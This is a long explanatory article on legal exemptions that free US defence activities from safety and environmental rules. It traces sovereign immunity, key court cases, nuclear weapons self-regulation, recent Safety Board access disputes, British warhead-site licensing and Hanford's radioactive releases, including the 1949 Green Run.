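# National-Security Exemptions from Safety and Environmental Law

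## What a national-security exemption is and what it exempts from

A national-security exemption is any legal device that frees a defence activity from a safety or environmental rule that would otherwise apply to it. The activity can be almost anything that armed forces and their suppliers do, such as enriching uranium, testing sonar, firing shells on a range or driving a truck. Some exemptions rest on a president's signed decision, and others only on a statute's silence. They matter a good deal in the United States, where the government is a huge landlord and manufacturer. In the 1970s the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies work, counted more than 20,000 federal facilities, from large military bases to fish hatcheries. People now also debate whether to exempt defence users of artificial intelligence from safety rules, which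 can make a system less capable.

Mercury is a good illustration. In July 1970 the Pennwalt chemical works at Calvert City, Kentucky, was discharging 1.54 pounds of mercury a day into the Tennessee River. By September it faced a federal suit under the Refuse Act of 1899, a ban on dumping waste in navigable waters. A table attached to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Hickel Reports Mercury Discharges Reduced by 86 Percent* (1970) lists both Pennwalt and a works that Olin Mathieson ran at Charleston, Tennessee. Olin had discharged 2.2 pounds a day in mid-July and, by its own figures, had cut that to 1.0 pound by late August.

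In the same state, at Oak Ridge, the government's Y-12 weapons plant used millions of pounds of mercury to separate lithium isotopes for hydrogen bombs. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 National Security Complex* (2019) estimates that about 240,000 pounds went directly into a creek between 1950 and 1982, an average of roughly 20 pounds a day. The department estimates that about 2 million pounds in total escaped into the environment or were unaccounted for. These numbers are rough because the plant kept poor inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, cites a 1983 estimate of 733,000 pounds released around the plant in the 1950s and 1960s.

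Y-12 does not appear in the 1970 table, but that proves little by itself. Most of the mercury had escaped in the 1950s, according to a speaker who addressed the Public Health Assessment Work Group, a panel on contamination at Oak Ridge. The table does list two other federal sites, a NASA laboratory in Cleveland and Hill Air Force Base in Utah, both with tiny discharges and neither facing a suit. The law provides better evidence than the table, since Tennessee could license, inspect and fine a private chemical works but not Y-12.

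### Sovereign immunity

The reason is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can regulate, fine or sue a government unless its legislature has clearly agreed. Heintz notes in *Federal sovereign immunity and clean water* that lawyers trace the doctrine, perhaps wrongly, to the English maxim that the king can do no wrong. Heintz also notes that the United States kept the doctrine although it has never had a king.

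When a state tries to regulate a federal polluter, the Constitution adds a second barrier. Federal law is supreme over state law, and since 1819 courts have therefore held that states may not control federal operations. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Justice Byron White combined the two principles, writing that a state may regulate a federal site only where Congress has authorised it in "clear and unambiguous" terms.

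In practice, this leaves federal plants unregulated by default. Suppose a state forbids any person to run a furnace without a permit. Private owners need a permit as soon as the law takes effect, but federal plants don't need one until Congress passes a law that clearly subjects them to state permits. This is true even if the state defines "person" to include government agencies, as Kentucky did. If Congress doesn't address the question or words the law ambiguously, a federal plant can run without a permit, and its managers don't have to apply for an exemption or give a reason for one.

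### Hancock v. Train and the 1977 amendments

In 1959 Congress first asked federal agencies to cooperate in reducing air pollution, but only as far as was practicable and their budgets allowed. By 1970 a Senate committee had concluded that the agencies were "notoriously laggard", and Congress replaced the request with a duty in section 118 of the Clean Air Act, which required federal facilities to comply with state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution" to the same extent as any person.

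Kentucky read this literally. Its clean-air plan, which the EPA approved in May 1972, forbade anyone to operate a source of air pollution without a state permit. State officials wrote to the Army about Fort Knox, Fort Campbell and an ordnance depot, to the Tennessee Valley Authority about two power stations, and to the Atomic Energy Commission about its uranium-enrichment plant at Paducah. All three agencies declined to apply, though each supplied or offered the data required on the application form. The EPA sided with them, and Kentucky sued.

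The case depended on what the word "requirements" covered. Everyone agreed that it included emission limits and the timetables for meeting them. Kentucky argued that it must also include permits, because the state used them to make operators produce data and keep to a schedule, and a duty the state could not enforce was meaningless.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two. A permit requirement lets a state stop a plant from running, even if the plant meets every other standard. White thought Congress would have said so explicitly if it had meant to give state officials that power over federal installations, and he found no such statement in the Act's text or drafting history. The states could still sue in federal court to enforce the emission limits. White did not claim that this was as good as a permit system, and he added that Congress "need only amend the Act" if it wanted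 a different result.

Congress did so the next year. Both houses accepted the invitation "to undo Hancock", in the words of the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). Under Section 118 as it stands today, in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 7418*, federal sites must obey requirements "whether substantive or procedural", including permits. They must also pay state fees and submit to state sanctions "notwithstanding any immunity". But the same section lets the president exempt a particular source for a year at a time. Unlike the 1970 text, it also lets him exempt whole classes of weapons, vehicles and equipment that are "uniquely military in nature".

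The amendments dealt with air, but the same dispute arose over the water and waste laws, which had their own wording. Ohio sued the Department of Energy in 1986 over its uranium-processing plant at Fernald, which lacked the hazardous-waste permit the law required. The department conceded that it needed permits and that a court could fine it for defying an order, but denied that a state could fine it for past violations. The sum at stake was $250,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992).

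The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the department, again because Congress had not been clear enough. Ohio warned that federal plants would not comply without the threat of fines for past violations. Justice David Souter replied that fines for disobeying a court order can be just as heavy. That is true, but those fines start only after someone has sued and won. Under the statutes at the time, a state could fine private polluters, but not federal ones, for past discharges.

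### Four routes out of a rule

Immunity is the background against which Congress, presidents and courts have created more specific exemptions. These take four forms.

- An exclusion limits a law's scope, so that the defence activity never falls under it. Under EPA regulations of 1997, a shell fired on a military range becomes "solid waste" only when someone removes it from the spot where it landed. Self-regulation, in which the agency that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules, is an exclusion on a larger scale; the Atomic Energy Act gave the nuclear weapons programme that arrangement.
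- A waiver is a named official's decision to suspend a rule that does apply, usually for a fixed time. In January 2008 President George W. Bush exempted Navy sonar exercises from the Coastal Zone Management Act.
- A standing exemption is a permanent exception for a class of equipment or activity, with no decision needed in each case. Since 2007 federal regulations have allowed the armed forces to kill migratory birds incidentally while training, provided that they take steps to limit serious harm to a species.
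- Protection from lawsuits leaves the rule in place and removes the remedy. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that environmental-review law covered an underground nuclear test, saw serious questions about the government's impact statement, and still declined to stop the test.

The shell, sonar and bird examples come from *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008), and the nuclear test example comes from *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002), both by the Congressional Research Service.

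The routes leave very different amounts of evidence. A waiver under the Clean Air Act has a signature and an expiry date, and the president must report it to Congress the following January with his reasons. An exclusion produces no paperwork, because the law never applied to the excluded activity. Counting waivers will therefore underestimate how often defence activities are exempt from a rule, possibly by a lot.

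### Compliance cost and capability penalty

Rules also differ in what people give up to obey them. Suppose an army truck costs $200,000, drives 400 miles on a full tank, and can use either of two exhaust filters that clean its fumes equally well.

The first filter adds $4,000, or 2%, to the truck's price and does not change its performance. This is a compliance cost. An army that had budgeted for 1,000 trucks can ask for another $4 million or buy only 980.

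The second filter is free but cuts the truck's range by 10%, to 360 miles. This is a capability penalty, a loss of performance caused by a safer design. The truck could drive 200 miles out and return without refuelling, and now it can manage only 180. The area it can serve from one depot shrinks by 19%, since area is proportional to the square of distance. Buying more trucks does not help a post 190 miles away, because none of them can get there and back.

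A delivery company would work out what each filter costs in dollars and pick the cheaper one, but this is harder for a military buyer. A legislature can make up a shortage of money, but lost performance matters relative to an opponent, who may not have fitted the filter. The loss also falls on a crew in the field rather than on a budget office, and nobody can know in advance when the missing 20 miles will matter. So one would expect armed forces to resist the second filter more strongly than the first.

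The line between cost and lost capability is not sharp. Paying for a bigger fuel tank would restore the lost range, and having 20 fewer trucks is also a loss of capability of a sort. But Congress drew a similar line in Section 118 of the Clean Air Act. The president may not exempt a federal source for lack of funds unless he has specifically asked Congress for the money and Congress has failed to provide it. The section sets no matching condition for an exemption sought because compliance would make a weapon worse.

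### The case for exemptions and the main objection

Secrecy is the most familiar argument for exemptions. A permit application describes what a plant does and in what quantities, and an impact statement discloses what the government plans to build. The Supreme Court accepted in 1981 that the secrecy of a defence project can shield its environmental paperwork from judicial review. A second argument is urgency. The Department of Defense has told Congress that seeking exemptions one at a time is onerous when it runs a vast number of exercises on hundreds of installations, and that one-year limits on exemptions are poorly suited to recurring training. A third argument is that weapons are unique, so a standard written for delivery vans may make no sense for a tank. The last argument concerns command authority. If a state official can refuse a permit, he can close a base, and an officer cannot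 answer both to him and to the chain of command.

Each of these arguments supports something narrower than a general exemption. Secrecy is at least as good a reason to use inspectors with security clearances as to have no inspectors. Urgency justifies a short waiver but gives little support for a permanent one. Uniqueness is a reason to exempt a tank, but not the base around it. Fort Campbell, for example, told Kentucky that Army regulations did not allow it to apply for a permit for its heating plants. Command authority is the hardest argument to answer, and it is close to what persuaded the Court in *Hancock*. Even there, the Court objected to the state's power to forbid operation, and the facilities still had to meet emission limits.

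The standard objection to these exemptions is that the operator decides whether to exempt itself. Most American clauses allow exemptions in the "paramount interest of the United States" or for national security, and the Congressional Research Service found that none of the statutes gives criteria for deciding when an activity qualifies. The decision often belongs to the president, who is somewhat separate from the operator. The separation is minimal under the Endangered Species Act, because the committee that rules on exemptions must grant one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security.

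Congress can check exemptions by refusing to grant them. The Department of Defense began asking for relief from six environmental laws in fiscal year 2003. By 2008 Congress had granted some relief from three and refused it on the other three, partly because the department had not shown that those laws harmed readiness, meaning units' ability to carry out their missions. But such a check works only if outsiders can find out what is going on, and the operator usually holds the measurements. Union Carbide, the contractor at Oak Ridge, wrote a report in June 1977 that put the mercury released there at about 2.4 million pounds. According to Salem Press, a reference publisher, the government marked the report "business confidential", a label that protects commerce rather than national security. The federal sites in Kentucky had volunteered their data, mostly about boilers and smokestacks, but nobody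 volunteered the mercury figure, and the public learned of the contamination in 1983.

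## How the nuclear weapons complex regulated itself, and how outside regulators came in

The Army built the first American atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the work to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and the plants that produced them, and it hired companies to run the plants. No outside agency licensed the plants. The commission set the safety rules itself, including limits on how much radiation a worker could receive and how much waste a plant could put into a river.

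The programme regulated itself because, at the time, few people outside it knew much about radiation and nearly everything about the plants was secret. But this meant that the people who had to deliver plutonium on schedule also decided how much to delay it for safety. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a Library of Congress study on this history. The study found that production had come ahead of safety because of urgency about the nuclear deterrent.

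### The licensing exclusion and the split of 1974

A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies build and run reactors under licence from the commission. The commission's own plants stayed outside the licensing system because Section 110 of the Act requires no licence to refine plutonium or run a plant "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". A company building a power reactor for an electric utility therefore had to satisfy the commission's licensing staff, but it could run a plutonium reactor for the commission under only its contract and the commission's internal rules.

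In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, having decided that one agency should not both develop nuclear energy and license it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing, and the plants and laboratories went to a development agency that became the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC also gained power over a few kinds of government facility, including demonstration reactors that feed a utility's grid and long-term stores for the department's high-level waste, according to the department's *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation*.

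The list did not include weapons plants. The department inherited both of the old commission's roles there, and it still sets radiation standards for itself and its contractors. The 1974 reform therefore left weapons plants with the conflict of interest it had removed at power stations. Congress later blocked outside licensing by forbidding the use of federal funds "for any purpose related to licensing of any defense activity or facility" of the department by the NRC.

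### Gaps in the general safety laws

In the 1970s Congress passed broad statutes on workplaces, water and waste that might have filled the gap, but almost none of them covered the nuclear plants.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 does not apply to working conditions for which another federal agency exercises its own safety authority, regardless of how well that agency does so. This exception spares employers from obeying two inspectors with conflicting rules. The Atomic Energy Commission already had authority over its contractors' workers, so the new federal workplace inspectors stayed out of the weapons plants.

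Water law had a different gap. In June 1976, six days before it decided *Hancock v. Train*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use the Clean Water Act to regulate three categories of nuclear material. These categories recur throughout nuclear law:

- Source material is uranium, thorium and the ores that contain them.
- Special nuclear material is plutonium and enriched uranium.
- Byproduct material is mostly whatever becomes radioactive while someone is making or using special nuclear material.

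Together they cover most of what is radioactive at a weapons plant.

The same categories appear in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the federal law that governs hazardous waste from its creation to its final disposal. As GAO explained in the 1980s, that law has two exclusions for atomic energy. One removes the three categories of nuclear material from the law's scope, and the other exempts the department wherever compliance would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act.

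The second exclusion caused trouble because the department was the first to judge what counted as inconsistent. Weapons plants produced a great deal of waste such as cleaning solvent with some uranium dissolved in it. The solvent alone is hazardous waste, and a private factory would need a permit to store it. If the department could treat the whole mixture as nuclear material, or treat the permit as an intrusion on its atomic work, the state could not regulate the solvent.

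### LEAF v. Hodel

The department first lost the argument over Y-12, the plant that had spilled the mercury. Early in 1983 a federal employee complained about pollution at Oak Ridge, and in May the department admitted the mercury losses. Two campaign groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department.

The department's lawyers relied on the waste law's exemption for "any activity or substance" subject to the Atomic Energy Act. They read this exemption to cover all the hazardous waste that the weapons complex generated. They also argued that compliance would force the department to disclose classified information.

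The Department of Justice took a narrower view in an opinion from the same period. It thought that the Department of Energy could escape particular requirements by showing a conflict, for example where a rule would make it publish restricted weapons data or prevent it from doing work that the Atomic Energy Act authorised. The Department of Energy would have to show this case by case, and usually could not do so for an ordinary drum of solvent.

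In April 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled in *LEAF v. Hodel* that the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal hazardous waste law, applied to the Y-12 weapons plant. Nuclear materials stayed outside the law, but it now covered the plant's ordinary hazardous waste. For the first time, a weapons plant had to answer to an outside regulator for a large part of its waste. The argument that secrecy ruled out such regulation was weak, because the law already let the president exempt a federal site for a year at a time.

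The ruling left open who would regulate mixtures of radioactive and chemical waste. In 1987 the department settled most of that question in favour of outside regulation, with a rule that defined byproduct material as only the radioactive atoms in a waste, not the chemicals around them. For a drum of solvent contaminated with uranium, the department now regulated the uranium, and the EPA or an authorised state regulated the solvent.

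### The Safety Board and the contractor fines of 1988

Chemical waste was an easier problem than plutonium accidents inside buildings, which were still under the department's sole authority. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, members of Congress doubted that the department could keep its plants safe without outside oversight.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Its staff of about 110 oversees roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites, with resident inspectors at five of those sites. The board is responsible only for safety at the places where people make, store and dismantle nuclear weapons, not for the safety of the weapons themselves.

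The board cannot write regulations or impose penalties. It acts mainly through formal recommendations, which it must publish for comment and the Secretary of Energy must answer in writing. The secretary may reject a recommendation, as one did in 2019 or soon after over the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The board also reports each year to congressional committees on any remaining safety problems.

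An outside board is useful for spotting safety problems even without the power to punish anyone, as two examples from GAO show. In January 2024 the board made a recommendation on the transport of radioactive material at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where the contractor had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. In another case it questioned the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River. The designers had assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation dose. This assumption was inconsistent with the department's other plutonium plants.

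In 1988, when Congress renewed the law that indemnifies the department's contractors for nuclear accidents, it also allowed the department to fine them up to $100,000 a day for each breach of its nuclear safety rules. It exempted some operators from the fines, including the University of California, which then ran the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. The department could not fine itself, and this was still self-regulation because the department wrote the rules and decided when to enforce them.

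### Rocky Flats and the return of state fines

On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that shaped plutonium into pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. They were looking for evidence of environmental crimes. The government owned the site, but a private company, Rockwell International, operated it, and a company cannot claim sovereign immunity. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and paid $18.5 million. The raid put every weapons contractor on notice that the criminal provisions of the waste and water laws already applied to it.

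Campaigners meanwhile sued the department over the same plant. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990) summarises a federal court ruling in Colorado that wastes stored at Rocky Flats fell under the hazardous waste law, and that the law covers the whole of any mixture of hazardous and other waste. The next year, the court found that the department had broken the law by storing mixed residues without a permit and told it to get one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

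States still could not fine the department for past violations. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled in the Fernald case, in an opinion by Judge Boyce Martin, that Congress had waived the government's immunity from such fines in both the waste law and the Clean Water Act. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 1992 in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*.

Congress responded to the Court's 1992 ruling within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 allowed states to fine federal sites for past violations of hazardous waste law, and allowed the EPA to issue orders to other federal agencies much as it would to a private firm. It also required the department to list its mixed waste and submit treatment plans to regulators for approval. Congress did not amend the Clean Water Act, however, so the part of the ruling that concerned water still stands. A state can fine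 a weapons plant for storing mercury badly, but not for having discharged mercury into a creek without a permit.

The resulting division of power is uneven. States and the EPA can enforce the law on chemical waste, including the chemical part of mixed waste, and Washington State has used that authority in its cleanup agreement at Hanford. The EPA can also enforce limits on radioactive air emissions. The Justice Department can prosecute contractors, and the Department of Energy can fine them. The Safety Board is the only independent federal body that oversees the dangers inside the buildings, which are the ones that might kill a plutonium worker, and it can only make recommendations. The NRC has the expertise and powers to do more, but it lacks jurisdiction.

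A fire at Savannah River in October 2026 shows the limits of this arrangement. According to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*, workers were recovering a rare type of plutonium inside a sealed safety box when material in the filters caught fire. They had done the job before, but that day they were handling "orders of magnitude greater quantities". The fire burned for 45 minutes. The extinguisher failed to put it out and released its chemicals into the room, slightly injuring a worker. The public learned these details from a one-page report by the Safety Board, which could publish what had gone wrong but could not order a repair. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes warheads, said that the public had never been at risk, and workers found no contamination.

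### The department's safety orders, 2025–2026

Self-regulation has grown again since 2025, most clearly for commercial reactors. When the NRC began work in 1975, the department kept the right to regulate its own reactors, a handful on government land used for research and weapons work. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the department to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026. Private companies are building these reactors to commercial designs, some of them outside the department's laboratories. Such companies would normally apply to the NRC for a licence, but under the new Reactor Pilot Program they apply to the department instead.

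The department then rewrote its safety rules for these reactors. It could do this quietly because many of its rules are internal "orders", which officials can change at any time without the public notice and comment required for a federal regulation. For *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and compared them with the old ones. Officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They had replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order. The department no longer required a named engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system. It had prohibited most discharges of radioactivity into public sewers, but now wrote that they "should be avoided".

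Page counts are weak evidence of a rule's quality, but replacing "prohibited" with "should be avoided" turns a duty into advice. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, called the changes "very clearly a loosening". The department told NPR that removing unnecessary regulation would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety" (*The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, 2026).

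The department had given the new orders to the ten companies in the programme but not to the public. It had posted them online by February. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the Idaho laboratory running the programme announced the posting in its reply to a freedom-of-information request.

One deletion, that of the principle known as ALARA, also affects weapons workers. For decades ALARA has required American nuclear operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The legal limit for a worker's radiation dose is 5 rem a year. Suppose that a welder's job would give him 3 rem, and that $2,000 worth of shielding would reduce this to 1 rem. Both doses are legal, so without ALARA his employer could skip the shielding that ALARA would normally require.

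Critics of ALARA argue that people apply it too zealously. Huff told Brumfiel that it had often gone beyond the "reasonable" and was worth reconsidering. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agreed that lowering doses had cost the industry money but did not think it had been much of a problem. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending ALARA in January 2026, partly to reduce "the economic and operational burden on nuclear energy". The new reactor orders had begun to omit it as early as August 2025.

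The change's reach into weapons work is less clear. In March 2026 the department told reporters it was still evaluating what to change, according to a story republished in Undark as *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026). The story pointed to Los Alamos, where technicians make plutonium pits while pipefitters and carpenters renovate the building around them. By July, according to Fortune (2026), the department had stopped using ALARA, and the NRC was planning to revise its own radiation rules. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission's exposure limits would not change.

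These are all compliance costs in the sense used earlier. Thinner shielding and fewer guards make a plant cheaper and quicker to build, and the government's reasons were to save money and meet a deadline. Nobody has claimed that ALARA reduced the performance of weapons. A programme that began as an exception for defence and research now also serves private firms that hope to sell electricity, so an exclusion can expand beyond its original justification without Congress voting to extend it.

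The department has a separate effort for the weapons plants, called Project Velocity. Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reports that it covers about 80 internal orders. A deputy director at Los Alamos described the aim as removing administrative barriers. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, a campaign group, says the purpose "appears to be to weaken safety regulations and oversight". Outsiders can't determine which account is right without seeing the drafts, and the department has refused to show them to the body that Congress created to review such rules.

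### The Safety Board loses its members and its access

The Safety Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had them since January 2025. When its acting chairman left that October, Patricia Lee became the only member, with a term until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). Staff have continued their reviews, including work on the plutonium building at Los Alamos (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025).

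The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations and could offer only nonbinding advice. The secretary could reject a recommendation but had to answer it in writing, whereas he can ignore advice. By that account, the power lapsed in January 2026. Lee was still signing alone in July, and in the autumn the Arms Control Association was still complaining that the White House had not nominated enough members.

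The department has also begun to restrict what the board's staff can see. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, wrote in a memo to the department's site managers that the board was an advisory agency, could review only standards already in force, and should not receive drafts. They told managers who thought a request might exceed the board's authority to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

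Lee attached the memo to a letter of protest she sent to Wright on 29 April, so both sides of the argument are public. In the letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) points out that the law requires the secretary to give it prompt access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". He may refuse access to anyone who lacks a security clearance or has no need for the information, but the law gives him no general power to decide what the board needs. The department had tried something similar in 2018, and Congress amended the law to stop it. The amended law also forbids the board to publish the department's deliberations, a rule that would be pointless if the board could not see them.

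The memo's treatment of weapons is even weaker. McConnell and Sosson cited the clause that excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's jurisdiction, but omitted the next sentence, which entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

The board has a much stronger argument about access than the officials do. But the officials are right that the board cannot enforce anything, so when the department refuses it access, its usual recourse is to tell Congress. In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress of eight explicit refusals in six months, after none in its previous report, and called its difficulties the most significant in its history. Wright had not replied to the April letter.

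Two of the cases concern Pantex, the NNSA-run plant in Texas where workers assemble and take apart nuclear warheads. The board wanted to review the electrical testers there because a faulty one could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA supported two meetings, then paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. Separately, NNSA's safety official approved requests to exempt two parts of Pantex permanently from the safety analysis rules, which require a nuclear facility to document its hazards and the controls that contain them. The board asked for the technical reviews behind these approvals, and NNSA refused, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

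The department may have good technical reasons for the Pantex exemptions. The board has also had its own troubles, including a feud among its members that had badly damaged staff morale by 2018, although GAO found in 2025 that it had dealt with 36 of the 41 recommendations for improving its management. But the access dispute continued in November, when Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the board was excluded from records at the Nevada test site. Meanwhile, the department's internal checks have weakened. Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, describes a report in which GAO counted 59 vacant posts of high concern for safety across the department's cleanup programme.

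### British licensing of Aldermaston and Burghfield

Officials who resist outside regulation often argue that it is incompatible with weapons work, and they can cite Rocky Flats as an example. The plant stopped making pits in late 1989 and never resumed, so the United States lost its only large pit factory. The raid was only one of the causes. The department also had its own safety problems to fix there, and the end of the Cold War removed most of the demand for pits. Still, someone who cares mainly about the stockpile could reasonably take the shutdown as a warning about outside regulation.

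Britain is a better test because it put working warhead plants under its civilian nuclear regulator. Aldermaston, in Berkshire, designs warheads and makes their nuclear components, and nearby Burghfield assembles and dismantles them. While the government ran the sites directly, Crown immunity exempted them from the licensing law that applied to nuclear power stations. The government hired a private contractor to manage them in 1993, and the civilian nuclear inspectorate licensed both sites in 1997. The sites stayed licensed when the government took the operating company back into public ownership in 2021.

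Britain's nuclear regulator, now called the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has enforcement powers that the American Safety Board lacks. It attaches conditions to a nuclear site licence, and it can require the operator to get consent before starting certain work, order it to shut an operation down, and prosecute it. After an electrical accident at Aldermaston in 2017, the regulator prosecuted the operator, and the judge fined it £1 million. The regulator does not assess the design of the warhead, which remains the responsibility of the Ministry of Defence. Congress set nearly the same limit on the Safety Board in 1988.

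Britain has kept nuclear-armed submarines on patrol throughout, so licensing evidently did not stop it from maintaining its warheads. Secrecy was not an insurmountable obstacle either.

The comparison is limited because Britain has a few hundred warheads while the United States has thousands, and because neither Berkshire site produces plutonium in reactors, the work that did so much damage at Hanford. Licensing may also have made new buildings slower and more expensive to build. A new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield has run more than six years late and cost over twice its original budget, but construction started before the design was mature, and American weapons projects without a licensing authority overrun too. The British record is good evidence that a small, established warhead programme can operate under an outside regulator with the power to stop work, but weaker evidence about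 a country trying to expand production quickly, as the United States now is.

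## Hanford: what production without outside regulation left behind

Hanford is a government site on the Columbia River in dry south-eastern Washington State. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, chose it because the river could cool reactors and few people lived nearby. Its plants made more than 70 tons of plutonium, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Hanford Leaking Tanks Agreed Order*. For most of the time they operated, the agency that wanted the plutonium also set the safety rules.

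Hanford is now one of the most contaminated nuclear sites in the world. It is weaker evidence against letting weapons programmes regulate themselves than it looks, because wartime haste and ignorance caused some of the damage, and civilian nuclear plants left expensive messes too.

### How plutonium production made waste

Operators loaded uranium fuel into a reactor, where neutrons converted a little of the uranium into plutonium. They took the fuel out, let it cool, and dissolved it in acid at a separation plant to extract the plutonium. The leftover liquid contained uranium, process chemicals and fission products (the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms).

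According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), Hanford produced about 525 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste between 1944 and 1988, or some 3,750 gallons for every pound of plutonium. Workers dumped some of it into the soil, buried some in drums, and put about 54 million gallons into 177 underground tanks.

Hanford has 149 waste tanks with a single steel shell inside concrete. The builders used carbon steel, which was cheaper than stainless. Acid corrodes carbon steel, so operators had to neutralise the waste with alkali before storing it, which increased its volume. Once the shell corrodes through, only cracked or porous concrete separates the waste from the ground. Double-shell tanks have a second steel liner to catch leaks, but Hanford did not start building them until the late 1960s and has only 28.

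Tank space was scarce, so operators sent more dilute liquid waste to ponds, trenches and "cribs", buried drains that let liquid seep into the soil. They relied on the soil to filter out contaminants. Soil filters plutonium and caesium fairly well because they cling to its particles, but it does little to stop tritium and nitrate, which travel with the water.

Eight of Hanford's nine reactors pumped cooling water from the Columbia River through the core once, held it briefly in basins and returned it to the river. In the core, neutrons made minerals in the water radioactive. A closed loop that reused the same water would have kept most of this radioactivity out of the river, but only the last reactor, finished in 1963, had one.

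Better tanks and closed cooling loops would have been purely compliance costs.

### Iodine and the value of waiting

Gases were a more urgent problem. Most fission products stayed in the acid when the fuel dissolved, but radioactive iodine bubbled out, went up the stack and settled on the surrounding farmland. The best account of Hanford's response comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate secret radiation work.

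Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the simplest remedy is to let the fuel cool longer before dissolving it. During the war this would have delayed the first bombs. In peacetime the delay mattered much less, because a plant that cools every batch for three months still produces the same amount of plutonium each month once the first batch is through, although it needs room to store more fuel while it cools.

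Between 1944 and 1947, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine (a curie is 37 billion atomic disintegrations a second). After the Atomic Energy Commission took over, its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford cooled its fuel for longer and, from 1948, fitted scrubbers and filters to the exhaust. By 1949, daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

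No outside regulator ordered any of this. That is the best evidence in Hanford's favour, and anyone who blames self-regulation for what happened at the site has to account for it. A plausible explanation is that the commission fixed this hazard because it was immediate and cheap to fix, while the liquid in the tanks could wait. ACHRE describes Hanford's early approach to other wastes as storing them and dealing with them later.

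### The Green Run

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making, and hoped to find out by detecting gases from their plants. It had already tried flying instruments past Hanford, but the emission controls there worked so well that the aircraft lost the signal within two miles. The Air Force, the commission and General Electric, which ran the site, therefore agreed to release more gas on purpose.

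On the night of 2–3 December 1949, Hanford's operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 or more, and left the scrubbers off. Fuel cooled so briefly is called "green", hence the name Green Run. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), the short cooling time was meant to imitate Soviet plants, which the Americans presumed were less careful.

After 16 days, or two half-lives, a quarter of the iodine remains in the fuel, compared with about one part in 2,400 after the usual 90 days. Shortening the wait therefore left about 600 times as much iodine, and turning off scrubbers that normally caught some 90% of it raised the release by another factor of ten. The test released about 7,800 curies of iodine, according to the test report, while the same fuel handled in the usual way would have released little more than one.

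The planners had predicted a release of about 4,000 curies, but a later recalculation put it at 11,000. For comparison, the Three Mile Island accident released about 15 curies. Bad weather also kept the plume around the site for days instead of letting it drift off at a height where aircraft could follow it. ACHRE found readings on vegetation up to 400 times the level then considered tolerable for permanent exposure, while the National Park Service (2023) gives 600 times for the town of Kennewick.

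Two of the officials responsible later disagreed about who had decided to go ahead in that weather. Jack Healy, of the site's radiation safety division, said he had made the decision and recalled no pressure. The other told GAO that the commission had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had overruled it.

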